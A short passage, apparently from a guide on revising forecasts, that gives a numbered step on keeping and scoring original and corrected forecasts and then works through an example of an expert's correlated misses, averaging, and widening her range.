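7. Keep the original forecast beside the corrected one, name a milestone in the next two years that would change your mind, and score both forecasts when the answer is known.

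The expert at the start of this section missed three times in the same direction. If the correlation between those misses is 0.8, they count as about 1.2 independent misses, too few to justify a shift. The equally weighted average of her 10-year forecast and the trend's 6 years is about 8 years. Widening her range by 31% makes it 3 to 19 years.
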